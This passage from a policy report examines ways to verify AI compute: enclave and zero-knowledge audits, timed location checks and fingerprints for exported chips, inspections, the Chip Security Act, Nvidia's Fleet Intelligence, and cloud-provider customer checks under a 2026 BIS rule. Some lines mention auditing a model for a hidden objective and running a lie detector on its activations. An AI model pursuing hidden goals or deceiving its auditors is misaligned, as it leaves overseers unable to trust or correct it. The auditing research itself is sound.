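| Main trust | Chip maker, its keys and the software in the enclave | Cryptographic assumptions and the proof software |
| Developer sees the questions | No | Yes |
| Computing overhead | A few percent on a GPU with tuned software | Roughly 40 to 90 times |
| Best suited to | Secret tests, long replies, analysis of a model's internals | Fixed tests whose result many parties must check |

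Stolen chip keys would let someone forge enclave results. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on enclaves from different manufacturers, so that each reader can rely on whichever they trust. This makes forgery harder, but it also makes theft easier because every enclave holds the model's weights and the audit's questions, and a thief needs to break only one. Rival governments that distrust each other's chip makers have a stronger reason to pay for zero-knowledge proofs. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for on-demand audits that need lasting evidence, and enclaves where the parties are willing to trust the hardware.

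Neither method stops a developer from testing many versions and publicising the best. Trask and colleagues cite a laboratory that tried 27 private variants on a public leaderboard and published the top score. A public log would reveal this only if it recorded every audit, including the failures.

Both methods suit a test that someone can write down in advance. Such a test can look inside the model. For example, agreed code in an enclave could read the activations, run a lie detector and release only its score. The methods are less useful to an auditor who does not yet know what to look for, because every follow-up question may need new code and a new approval, and a single score gives few clues about what to ask next. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which researchers with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team limited to an API did not.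 The investigators of the Hugging Face breach likewise had to read transcripts before they knew which patterns to count. Auditors still need direct access for this kind of work, but they could then turn their findings into a fixed test and have the developer prove the result for each new model.

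## Checking where a chip is

A chip's signed report identifies the chip and its firmware but not the country it is in, and American export controls depend on the country. For example, a seller may lawfully ship a server to Malaysia even though moving it from there to Shenzhen would be illegal. After delivery, the seller has little evidence of its own about where the server goes.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reviews checks that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the export controls, could introduce within about a year. They include checks that use paperwork and inspectors and one based on the speed of light.

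### Timing a signed reply

The location check times the same challenge-response exchange that attestation uses. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. The server uses its own clock, so the chip's owner can't affect the measurement by changing the time on their machine.

The signal has to travel to the chip and back. If the whole exchange takes t seconds, the chip's distance from the server is at most

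d = (signal speed × t) / 2.

Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore. At the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km a second, a signal would take 17.3 milliseconds to get there and back. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore in under 17 milliseconds is therefore not in Shenzhen. Light in glass fibre covers only about 200,000 km a second, so the round trip through an ordinary cable would take at least 26 milliseconds. The 17-millisecond limit is safer, because radio and satellite signals travel at nearly the full speed of light.

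An honest data-centre operator should be able to meet that limit. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km from Singapore, so a round trip by fibre takes about 3 milliseconds, which leaves 14 milliseconds for detours, congestion and the signature itself. The signature has to be quick, since every millisecond it takes adds 150 km to the bound. Congestion can only lengthen a trip, so the server can send many challenges and keep the fastest reply.

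A reply in 16 milliseconds puts the chip within 2,400 km of Singapore. That rules out Shenzhen but not all of China, because the southern end of the island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore. The reply must arrive within about 13 milliseconds to rule out Hainan as well.

### Why a late reply proves little

The timing of a reply can prove that a chip is near a landmark, but not that it is far away. A late reply may come from a chip in another country, or from one in the next building whose connection is congested or whose owner delayed the reply on purpose.

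A slow reply to a location check would be poor evidence in a smuggling trial, but a rule could require owners to show that their chips are in permitted places. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that if the measurements cannot exclude a restricted location, the regulator could assume the chip is there. An owner who slowed the replies would then only attract suspicion. An honest owner with a bad connection would also attract suspicion, which is a good reason to follow a failed check with another kind of check before imposing a penalty.

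Unexpectedly fast replies are more dangerous than slow ones because they can make a chip seem closer to the verifier than it is. Some location systems estimate distance from typical internet delays instead of the physical limit. This is more precise for ordinary traffic, but a private line or satellite link can beat the typical delay. For example, if traffic from Shenzhen to Singapore usually takes 40 milliseconds, a verifier might accept any reply under 35 milliseconds as proof that a chip is not in Shenzhen. A chip in Shenzhen with a direct connection could reply in 30 milliseconds and pass. Using the physical limit of 17 milliseconds prevents this, but it leaves a larger area where the chip could be and causes more chips in permitted locations to fail the check.

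Even with the physical limit, the check is reliable only if the chip's key stays secret and the landmark server reports accurate times. An owner who extracts the key can put it in a decoy near the landmark, which signs the replies while the real chip runs in another country. Someone who controls the landmark can falsify the times. A company that resells servers probably can't do either, but a state might be able to do both.

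### What several landmarks add

Each landmark puts the chip inside a circle, and the chip must be inside all of the circles. Jakarta is about 2,700 km from the south of Hainan, so a chip that responds to a server in Jakarta within 17 milliseconds is not in Hainan, even if its reply to Singapore was too slow to rule Hainan out.

Having several landmark servers also makes the system harder to disrupt or deceive. An attacker can overload one landmark with traffic or corrupt its clock, but doing this consistently to many is harder. O'Gara and colleagues cite a protocol that still works when an attacker controls a certain share of the landmarks. Records of a message's route through the internet can give further evidence for or against a claimed location.

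More landmarks do not change the meaning of a late reply. A chip that answers every server slowly could still be anywhere.

Checking location by response time is also difficult near borders. A data centre 50 km from a restricted country would have to answer a nearby server within a third of a millisecond, including the time for the signature. For such places, O'Gara and colleagues suggest satellite systems, which might be more accurate. Ordinary GPS is a poor choice because an adversary can fake its signals. Some newer satellite services authenticate their signals, but the data centre would need an antenna, and possibly a secure clock near the chip to stop someone from replaying old signals.

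### The prototype, the price and chips in transit

Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have already built a rudimentary location check for Nvidia's H100, though they give no accuracy figures. The prototype suggests that existing chips can be checked without a hardware redesign, but it is not evidence that the check would work against a smuggler trying to fool it. Nvidia has since confirmed that it is developing its own version, which uses the communication delay between a chip and Nvidia's servers and will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips.

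The method looks cheap. Avellar and Grunewald give a cost of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5–12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. They credit both figures to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne, so the two publications are not independent sources for the cost. Even if the true cost were several times higher, it would be small compared with the price of the chips. For a million exported chips, $12.5 million a year is $12.50 per chip per year. Investigating chips that fail the location check would cost extra.

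A chip can answer a location challenge only after someone has installed it, switched it on and connected it to a network, so the check cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage. A buyer could receive a thousand chips in Malaysia and send them on unopened. The verifier would notice only that the chips had never reported, and only if it had a list of the chips it expected and a date by which they should be running. Some secure data centres also keep their machines off the internet, which O'Gara and colleagues list as an unsolved problem for location checks.

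### Fingerprints in place of keys

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tried to verify a chip's location without relying on a secret key. Manufacturing leaves small differences between chips of the same model, which a suitable program can measure. Since there is no key to steal, an owner who wants to deceive the verifier would have to imitate the chip's physical behaviour.

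One fingerprinting program makes a GPU's processing blocks compete to increase a shared counter and records the number each block reads. The order in which the blocks reach the counter varies from one GPU to another, so the list of numbers serves as a fingerprint. The server also sends a seed, a number that sets random delays and selects which part of each block to use. A different seed produces a different fingerprint, so an old fingerprint can't be reused when the server sends a new seed.

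Before selling the chip, the manufacturer would run the program with many seeds and store the results. Later, the server would send the chip one of those seeds, compare the answer with the stored result and time the reply.

Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 rented H200 GPUs, running it ten times with each of two seeds on every GPU, for 480 runs in all. For each GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as the manufacturer's records and two as later checks. They measured the difference between two fingerprints by adding up the differences between corresponding numbers, and matched each check to the closest stored fingerprint.

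| Check | Correct GPU identified | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3–99.5% |
| Better match of two runs | 100% | 98.5–100% |

This result fills a gap left by Alpay and Alpay's timing certificates, which distinguished different GPU models but not two GPUs of the same model. However, the test covered only 24 GPUs. A group of a million is much more likely to include two with similar fingerprints, and Tee and Happel expect that larger groups would require more runs. They have not yet established whether a fingerprint survives transport, restarts, ageing and changes in temperature.

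For checking location, the more serious problem is that each run takes about 2.9 seconds, far longer than a signal takes to travel between the server and the chip. The server has to subtract the expected running time before it can calculate a distance, and to detect a difference of 17 milliseconds, that estimate must be accurate to within about 0.6%. An owner who made the program run 1% faster, perhaps by raising the chip's clock speed, would save 29 milliseconds. That is more than the round trip between Shenzhen and Singapore by fibre, so the owner could move the chip to Shenzhen and it would still reply on time.

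Tee and Happel recognise this weakness and say the protocol is secure only if nobody can speed the program up or simulate the chip quickly enough. They do not report how much the running time varied. Using a quick signature for the timing and a slow fingerprint for the identity would not solve the problem, because nothing would show that both came from the same machine.

Recording enough answers would also take time. Each seed can be used for only one check, so daily checks over five years would need about 1,825 seeds. With eight runs per seed, as in the experiment, the manufacturer would spend almost 12 hours testing each chip. Weekly checks would reduce this to less than two hours.

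Fingerprints seem more promising when an inspector examines the chip in person. A delay of 2.9 seconds is then harmless, and the fingerprint could reveal that an owner had moved a serial number from one chip to another.

### Registries, inspections and return requests

Every location check needs a record of where the chip is supposed to be. BIS has licence applications and export filings, but these show how many chips a customer has received over time, not how many are in a building today. Only data centres in one export programme must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

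The record is harder to keep because Nvidia sells only some chips directly. Others pass through server makers, distributors and many small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry of serial numbers and owners. For the registry to cover resale between foreign companies, other governments would have to help, and some may refuse.

The ratings in this table are Avellar and Grunewald's.

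| Check | Effectiveness | Intrusion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Low | Not invasive | Forged papers and resale through intermediaries |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Cost and staged equipment |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, during set-up | Faked video |
| Live video tour | Medium | Relatively invasive | Faked video and staged equipment |
| Random return request | High | Relatively invasive | Dependence on a registry, swapped serial numbers |
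| Timed reply | High | Not invasive | Stolen keys and chips that are not online |

The high rating for timed replies is reasonable for commercial smugglers but generous for a state that can extract keys.

On-site inspection is the most familiar method, and a 2026 case shows how it can fail. American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive and another senior employee, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, the real servers had already gone to China when the conspirators prepared for an inspection by setting out non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the visit.

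The serial numbers on the replica servers' stickers would have matched an inspector's list, but a replica could not have signed a random number sent by the inspector, because it has no chip or key. Avellar and Grunewald recommend using serial numbers as a first screen and attestation from a powered-on chip as confirmation. They also advise inspectors to look for tampered labels and to check visitors' credentials against a list submitted in advance.

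Replicas would have been even less likely to pass a check by a landmark server. The missing chips would either have failed to respond or, if someone in China had connected them, responded too slowly. But BIS would have learned this only if a rule had required reports from those chips.

Remote video costs less than a visit, but the same replicas can fool a camera, and AI can now generate a convincing live feed of a data centre that does not exist. An auditor can make faking a feed harder by giving unexpected instructions, such as asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Fixed cameras can sign their footage with a key stored in the hardware and film each other to reveal tampering. These measures don't show that a server works, so an auditor still needs a signed reply from the chip.

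Under a random return request, BIS would pick serial numbers from the registry and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to an American embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would examine each chip and send it back, so inspectors would not need to visit the owners. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation.

The burden on owners should be modest. Data centres already replace broken GPUs, and a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre found that the centre replaced about 0.45% of them a year. BIS could also lend a chip while the owner's is away. The embassies would have more to do, since they would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting with high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

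Large diversions would be easy to catch this way. If a customer had sent half its chips to China, five random requests would include at least one missing chip about 97% of the time. If only 1% were missing, it would take about 300 requests to have a 95% chance of including one, which would soon strain an embassy. A 48-hour deadline might also give a smuggler enough time to bring a single chip back from a neighbouring country. A shorter deadline would prevent this more reliably, but a larger number of honest owners would miss it.

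BIS does not have the staff to visit every data centre or collect chips everywhere. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest relying on timed replies for continuous checks, adding video where something looks odd, and saving visits for high-risk exports and serious anomalies. This order makes sense because timing checks are easy to repeat and inspectors can start with the chips that fail them. Avellar and Grunewald also want BIS to accredit private auditors, though no system for doing so exists yet.

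Koopmanschap and Barten's warning about undeclared data centres has less force here than for compute thresholds. A regulator looking for a secret training run may not know that the building exists, but one checking on exported chips has a list of what the customer bought, so an empty rack is already evidence. The regulator may never find out where the chips went, but it can still refuse to let the customer have more.

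### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require exporters to secure advanced AI chips against diversion. The sponsors said the necessary technology already existed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version unanimously in March 2026.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main duty in the committee's version of the act. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce must require each covered chip sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks for illegal diversion. The mechanism must be feasible at the time of enactment. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the definition includes periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site.

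The bill therefore does not require the government to use timed replies from chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chip as options. A company attestation here is a statement by the company, without a cryptographic signature from the chip. The Commerce Department could satisfy the committee's text with inventories, without requiring any chip to reply to a landmark server.

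Rehman, who has no legal training, objects to the word "periodic" because a customer who knows when auditors are coming can rearrange the evidence. The replicas in the Super Micro case support the objection. But the text does not forbid surprise visits, so the Department could still require them. Rehman also considers a year too long and notes that the 2025 version had shorter deadlines. Avellar and Grunewald allow about a year for introducing any of their methods, but the Department could act sooner.

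The committee's wording covers chip exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. It appears to leave out chips already abroad that stay with their owner. If so, the law would do little about those chips for some years, unless the Department or the manufacturers dealt with them separately.

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, along with two others aimed at China. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

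Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first endorsed adding the three chip bills to the annual defence bill on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congressional leaders had needed only his approval to attach them, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act has a good chance of becoming law.

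As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text but expected to do so within days. Faisal describes the act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that negotiators kept the choice of method. The published text will show whether they also kept the one-year deadline and the definition of a security mechanism. If the committee's deadline stands and the President signs the bill this winter, the duty would begin by the winter of 2027–28.

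### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has started to require location checks before any law requires them. On 30 November 2026, it announced that neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Three days later, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged in Senate testimony that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

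Fleet Intelligence is free software that Nvidia introduced in 2025 to help customers see where their GPUs are, monitor their condition and check their integrity cryptographically. It estimates location from server readings and communication delays, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That number is about 0.5% of Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

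Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. A new compliance chief will report to Huang and the board, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). These measures should help against careless customers and unsophisticated smugglers, and they give the company a reason to ask questions when the chips from a large order never come online.

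The requirement applies to neoclouds, so a foreign company that buys chips for its own use can avoid it. A front company could also accept Nvidia's terms, receive the chips and never connect them. Nvidia would then have to notice that the chips hadn't connected and be willing to act, even though it might lose a customer. Faisal reports that the tool can track processors for US government audits, which would let someone other than the seller look for missing chips. How often the government requests audits and whether Nvidia must report failures without being asked matter at least as much as the accuracy of the timing.

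### The industry's objections

Nvidia's best-known objection, made in August 2025, is that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). A backdoor is a hidden way into a system.

This argument is strong against a secret remote off-switch but much weaker against a timed reply. A landmark server identifies a chip and times its answer, and it does not need the power to change what the chip does. Disabling chips in forbidden regions is a separate proposal. Manufacturers could publish the protocol for customers to inspect. Some risk remains, because any firmware that answers messages from the internet can contain a flaw. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want the part that handles the challenge to have only a limited connection to the rest of the chip.

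In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor of the bill, gave a different account in November. Newsroom America, relaying an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia representatives told Foster in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

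Foster supports the bill, so his account would be weak evidence by itself. But the H100 prototype exists, and Nvidia has since made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers, which it would be unlikely to do if checking location were infeasible. The complaint that location checks are untested is easier to defend. Nobody has published a trial in which a determined owner tries to deceive a location check on thousands of chips, and the rate of false alarms in places with poor networks is also unknown. Commerce could run such a trial during the year the bill allows.

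The industry also fears losing customers' trust. Foreign buyers may not want a chip that reports to an American company, especially if they suspect that the American government will later ask for more than the chip's location. Checks aimed at particular countries can also offend honest customers there. International Computer Concepts, an American server company, has a hub in Malaysia. One of its sales executives, Richard Rudometkin, told Martin that the November export rules risk "vilifying an entire region". His customers there had already passed background checks and now face another layer of approval.

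O'Gara and colleagues argue that reliable location evidence could reduce this kind of friction. A government that can tell where chips are has less reason to restrict sales to every country smugglers might pass through. The November rules require licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because BIS considers the risk of diversion higher there. If a buyer in Malaysia could get a licence faster by letting its chips respond to a landmark server, it might lose less business from the check than from the delay. Rudometkin said his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence on those terms.

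The bargain works only if the government relaxes some restriction in return. It has reason to hesitate, because a chip in Kuala Lumpur can pass every location check while a company in Shenzhen rents it over the internet.

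## Cloud providers as a checkpoint

A company in Shenzhen that uses a chip in Kuala Lumpur without owning it has to rent it from a cloud provider. The provider controls the machine, bills the customer and can close the account, so it can check some facts about its customers without any new hardware.

### What a provider already records

Ansari notes that cloud providers record the chip types and chip-hours on a customer's bill, as well as how the network connected the chips and how much power and bandwidth they used. Providers use this information to bill customers, improve their service, and catch fraud.

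The check would start before the customer gets any chips, with what banks call "know your customer" rules. Avellar and Grunewald propose a strict version for high-risk chip sales, and most of it would suit rentals too. The seller collects the customer's registration number, its parent companies and ultimate owners, the names of its executives and large shareholders, and the intended use. It then compares these names with government lists such as the Entity List, which names organisations that need a special licence to receive American goods. Commercial software can search company filings for hidden links, though it will miss any owner missing from its data.

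The seller can also check whether the order makes sense for the buyer. A small biology laboratory that wants thousands of chips should have to explain why. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of this check as low, because a sophisticated buyer can set up or acquire a company whose business would justify the order.

Egan and Heim, whose proposal Ansari describes, would have providers keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. When a customer triggers a warning, the provider could report the customer to the regulator or refuse more capacity until it gets an explanation. Executive Order 14110 included identity checks on foreign customers of American providers, but no American rule now requires all of these steps.

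### An estimate from an invoice

Suppose a customer rents 5,000 chips for 60 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP a second. The invoice shows

5,000 × 24 × 60 = 7.2 million chip-hours.

A chip running at its peak for an hour performs 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP, so the whole rental could have provided at most 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. To estimate the actual total, the provider has to multiply this maximum by utilisation, which is not on the invoice.

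| Assumption about the rental | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|
| 30% utilisation | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| 40% utilisation | 1.04 × 10^25 |
| 50% utilisation | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 40% utilisation, but the chips stood idle for a quarter of the time | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| 40% utilisation, with 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The same invoice could put the customer above or below the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. A utilization range of 30% to 50% means an error of 25% either side of the midpoint, which the European Commission would accept from a developer. The arithmetic format creates more uncertainty, because an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the invoice does not show which the customer used.

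A provider with better records can narrow the range. Avellar and Grunewald suggest measuring utilisation directly where possible, and otherwise inferring it from power consumption or using a standard assumption.

The ceiling is more useful than the best estimate for deciding which customers to question. At full speed, it takes 2.8 million chip-hours to reach 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 1.4 million in 8-bit. A customer who has used fewer than 1.4 million hours on these chips cannot have crossed the threshold on them, whatever its utilisation. The provider can therefore ask only the few larger customers for details.

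A large total of chip-hours does not prove that the customer trained a large model. Those 7.2 million hours could have gone into training forty small models or answering requests from the public. The cluster's configuration helps distinguish these uses. If a fast network connected all 5,000 chips for two months, one large training run is a reasonable guess, while 625 separate eight-chip servers suggest another use.

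### Guessing the workload

Some researchers have tried to recognise AI training from a machine's behaviour. Training produces distinctive patterns of power use and network traffic across the cluster, and of processor activity and memory traffic on each machine. Another possible signal is the share of a chip's instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, since neural networks do this constantly. A classifier can learn from labelled examples which patterns indicate training.

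Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using the MIT Supercloud Dataset. That data comes from a university research cluster whose users had no reason to disguise their work, and whose Nvidia V100 chips are several generations older than those in frontier clusters. Ansari, writing in April 2026, found that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against customers who disguise training as another kind of computing. Accuracy also falls when a customer spreads training over several providers.

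The 95% figure is therefore encouraging for a provider with honest customers, but it is weak evidence that a provider could catch a customer who disguises a workload. Disguise would probably waste some of the computing power the customer is paying for. A good test would measure how much, because a disguise that wastes a lot of it deters cheating even when it avoids detection.

Even when no one disguises their jobs, most of the flags from a classifier with 95% accuracy can be false if violations are rare. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, 20 of which are undeclared training runs, and the classifier is wrong about 5% of each group. It flags 19 of the 20 training runs, but also 49 of the 980 other jobs, so almost three-quarters of its flags are false. A flag would justify questioning the customer, but hardly closing the account.

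Power use alone is a cruder signal. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari, or an average of 150 kilowatts. A provider's own meters would easily detect that load, but Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection mistakes other heavy computing for AI training.

### The American rule of November 2026

BIS decided in 2009 that American export controls did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it repeated this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy an advanced chip could therefore rent access to one in another country.

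BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, narrows this gap. Anyone who exports the chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives certain companies "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power". These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

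Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so 750 such chips reach the threshold. At 40% utilisation, they would need more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP.

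The American threshold measures the computing capacity available to the customer, whereas the European one measures the computation used to train a model. Providers can check capacity much more easily because they only have to count the chips they make available, without guessing how heavily customers use them.

A provider cannot avoid the threshold just by splitting a Chinese customer's chips between two of its buildings, because the rule counts "linked" data centres together. Data centres are linked if their networks let them share resources and balance work as one system. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. It also suggests they consider commenting on the threshold and how the rule combines sites, which they can do until 19 January 2027.

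Who needs the licence depends on when the Chinese customer arrives:

- If the seller knows about the customer before shipping the chips, the seller needs a licence.
- If a foreign data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold later, its owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs one.
- A data centre that was already doing so has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

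BIS will decide applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop or social network shows its users.

BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. Avellar and Grunewald explain that, under existing BIS guidance, warning signs create a duty to ask questions, and a company may not tell its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what they want the chips for.

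A separate BIS policy covers licences for chips sold directly to buyers in China and Macau. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the buyer must screen remote users. If the chips will be rented out, the applicant must also verify that nobody will pass model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without permission.

### What the rule leaves unverified

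A provider can count its chips, but its records don't include several of the facts that decide whether the rule applies. The rule covers indirect access, yet a provider that rents to a company in Singapore may see only that company's account. If the company resells the capacity to a Chinese developer, the provider's invoices don't change. The provider can forbid resale in its contract, though it would need some way to detect a breach.

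The exemption for recommender systems is also hard to police. Large recommenders are neural networks and run on the same chips as language models. To check a customer's claim that it is using 2,000 chips to recommend videos, a provider would have to distinguish one kind of AI from another, and the customer might have a strong reason to mislead it. The MIT result comes from cooperative users and does not show that anyone can make this distinction reliably.

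BIS also has limited power to inspect records abroad. It can fine a foreign company, and the Justice Department can seek extradition, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that following chips through foreign companies may be impractical without local governments' help. Most data centre operators probably care more about losing future chip supplies than about these penalties. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing.

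Renting from American data centres is another possible route. The rule's summary describes restrictions on shipments to overseas data centres, and a chip that never leaves the United States is not an export in the usual sense. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, warned in May that restricting only foreign rentals would encourage Chinese firms to rent from data centres in America. It discussed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would treat remote access as an export and so let BIS require cloud companies to verify their customers wherever the machines are. Congress was still considering the bill in July 2026.

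### Auditing what providers rent out

Providers earn money from the customers they are supposed to check, so they need to be checked too. Avellar and Grunewald propose "compute provisioning audits". A provider would gather its cluster logs, bills and any measurements of utilisation or power, and link them to customer identifiers. It would calculate the FLOP for each customer and compare the total hours with the hours it billed. Twice a year, it would send the results to BIS or an accredited auditor. To limit the burden, the audits could cover only large customers in high-risk places.

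Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as medium in effectiveness and relatively invasive, and no export regime uses it yet. They designed it for possible limits on the total compute a foreign provider may sell to a customer. To enforce the November rule, an auditor would instead need to know the largest number of chips that Chinese companies could use at any one time. The auditor should be able to work this out from the cluster logs if they record when each allocation began and ended.

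Because the provider does the calculation itself, it could leave a customer out of both its logs and its bills and still submit consistent figures. An auditor therefore needs an independent count of the chips, from export records or a tool such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence.

The auditor can use that count to check whether the reported hours match the hours available. A provider with 10,000 chips has about 43.7 million chip-hours to sell in half a year. If its reports account for 30 million, it should be able to explain the other 13.7 million as idle time, repairs or its own use. At 40% utilisation, the missing hours would be enough for nearly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Electricity bills would help show whether the chips were idle.

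Reports every six months would also arrive too late to stop a run like the 29-day one in the earlier example, which could begin and end between two reports. Stopping such a run would depend on the provider acting on its own warnings, and the audits would later show whether it had.

### Getting around the provider

A customer can divide its work among several providers. If the 7.2 million chip-hours from the invoice were split evenly among six, each would see only 1.2 million, too few to rule out an innocent explanation. A Chinese company could likewise rent 700 chips from each of ten providers and stay under the November threshold at every one. If it joined them in a single training run, the sites might count as linked, but no provider would necessarily know about the others.

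Avellar and Grunewald would address this with an information-sharing platform like those banks use against fraud. Cloud companies might resist showing their customer lists to competitors, but they could instead report to a regulator, which would add up the totals. Either way, the regulator or platform has to recognise the same owner behind different accounts, and the total would omit providers in countries that stay out of the system. Splitting one training run makes it less efficient, because the machines have to exchange results over slower long-distance connections. Ansari nevertheless counts distributed training among the main threats to compute governance.

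Shell companies defeat simple identity checks. Avellar and Grunewald propose that accredited auditors review how sellers check their customers and compare the sellers' reports with shipping records to find customers the sellers left out. A provider can also check where a customer's money comes from. If a chip-hour costs $2, the rental in the example costs more than $14 million, and a six-month-old company with no products should be able to show how it got that much. A state can supply its front company with a plausible history and a real bank balance, so these checks will mostly stop commercial buyers.

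Developers that own their chips do not need to rent from a cloud provider. Some of the largest, such as Google, run their own data centres, and a provider that trains its own models would be reporting on itself. For these companies, regulators need other evidence, such as inspections or reports signed by the chips. The cloud check is more useful against companies barred by export controls from buying advanced chips, because renting is one of the few ways they can use such chips that looks lawful. It is least useful against dangerous work that needs little compute. Avellar and Grunewald note that this may include some weapons research, and that its sponsors might find enough chips at home or through smugglers.

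Customers could also reasonably object that a cloud company may compete with the developers who rent from it, and that even a record of chip-hours could reveal when a rival is preparing a new model. Under Egan and Heim's version, the intrusion is small because providers count hours without opening files, and a regulator could forbid them to use the totals commercially. Classifying workloads requires more detailed monitoring. If the customer uses confidential mode, which turns off Nvidia's performance counters, the provider can observe only power and network traffic. A developer that wants to prove what it ran without showing the provider its data would have to offer other evidence, such as records that a verifier can check by repeating parts of the work.

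## Checking what a data centre computed

A developer that opens its records to a verifier is claiming that its chips did the declared work as described and that they did nothing else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) treats these claims as separate problems, because evidence for one may be useless for the other. A company could document a 20-day training run honestly and leave out what the same chips did for the rest of the month.

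A verifier can test the first claim by repeating small parts of the work. Testing the second requires a record of the chips' activity that the developer did not write.

### Repeating part of a training run

In each step of training, the chips process a batch of data and slightly adjust the model's weights. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that a developer keep enough records for someone else to redo any stretch of these steps. The records were meant to help a company show, in an ownership dispute, that it had trained a model and not stolen it, and to help check work outsourced to untrusted machines.

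The prover saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights, every k steps. It also records its settings, the data it used in each step, and hashes of that data. To check a segment, the verifier loads one checkpoint, runs the next k steps on the same data, and compares the resulting weights W′ with the prover's next checkpoint W. It accepts the segment if

distance(W′, W) ≤ δ,

where δ is a tolerance for small differences between machines. The verifier also tests whether the run's starting weights look random. If training began from an existing model, the prover has to supply a proof for that model too. Otherwise a thief could present a stolen model as a starting point.

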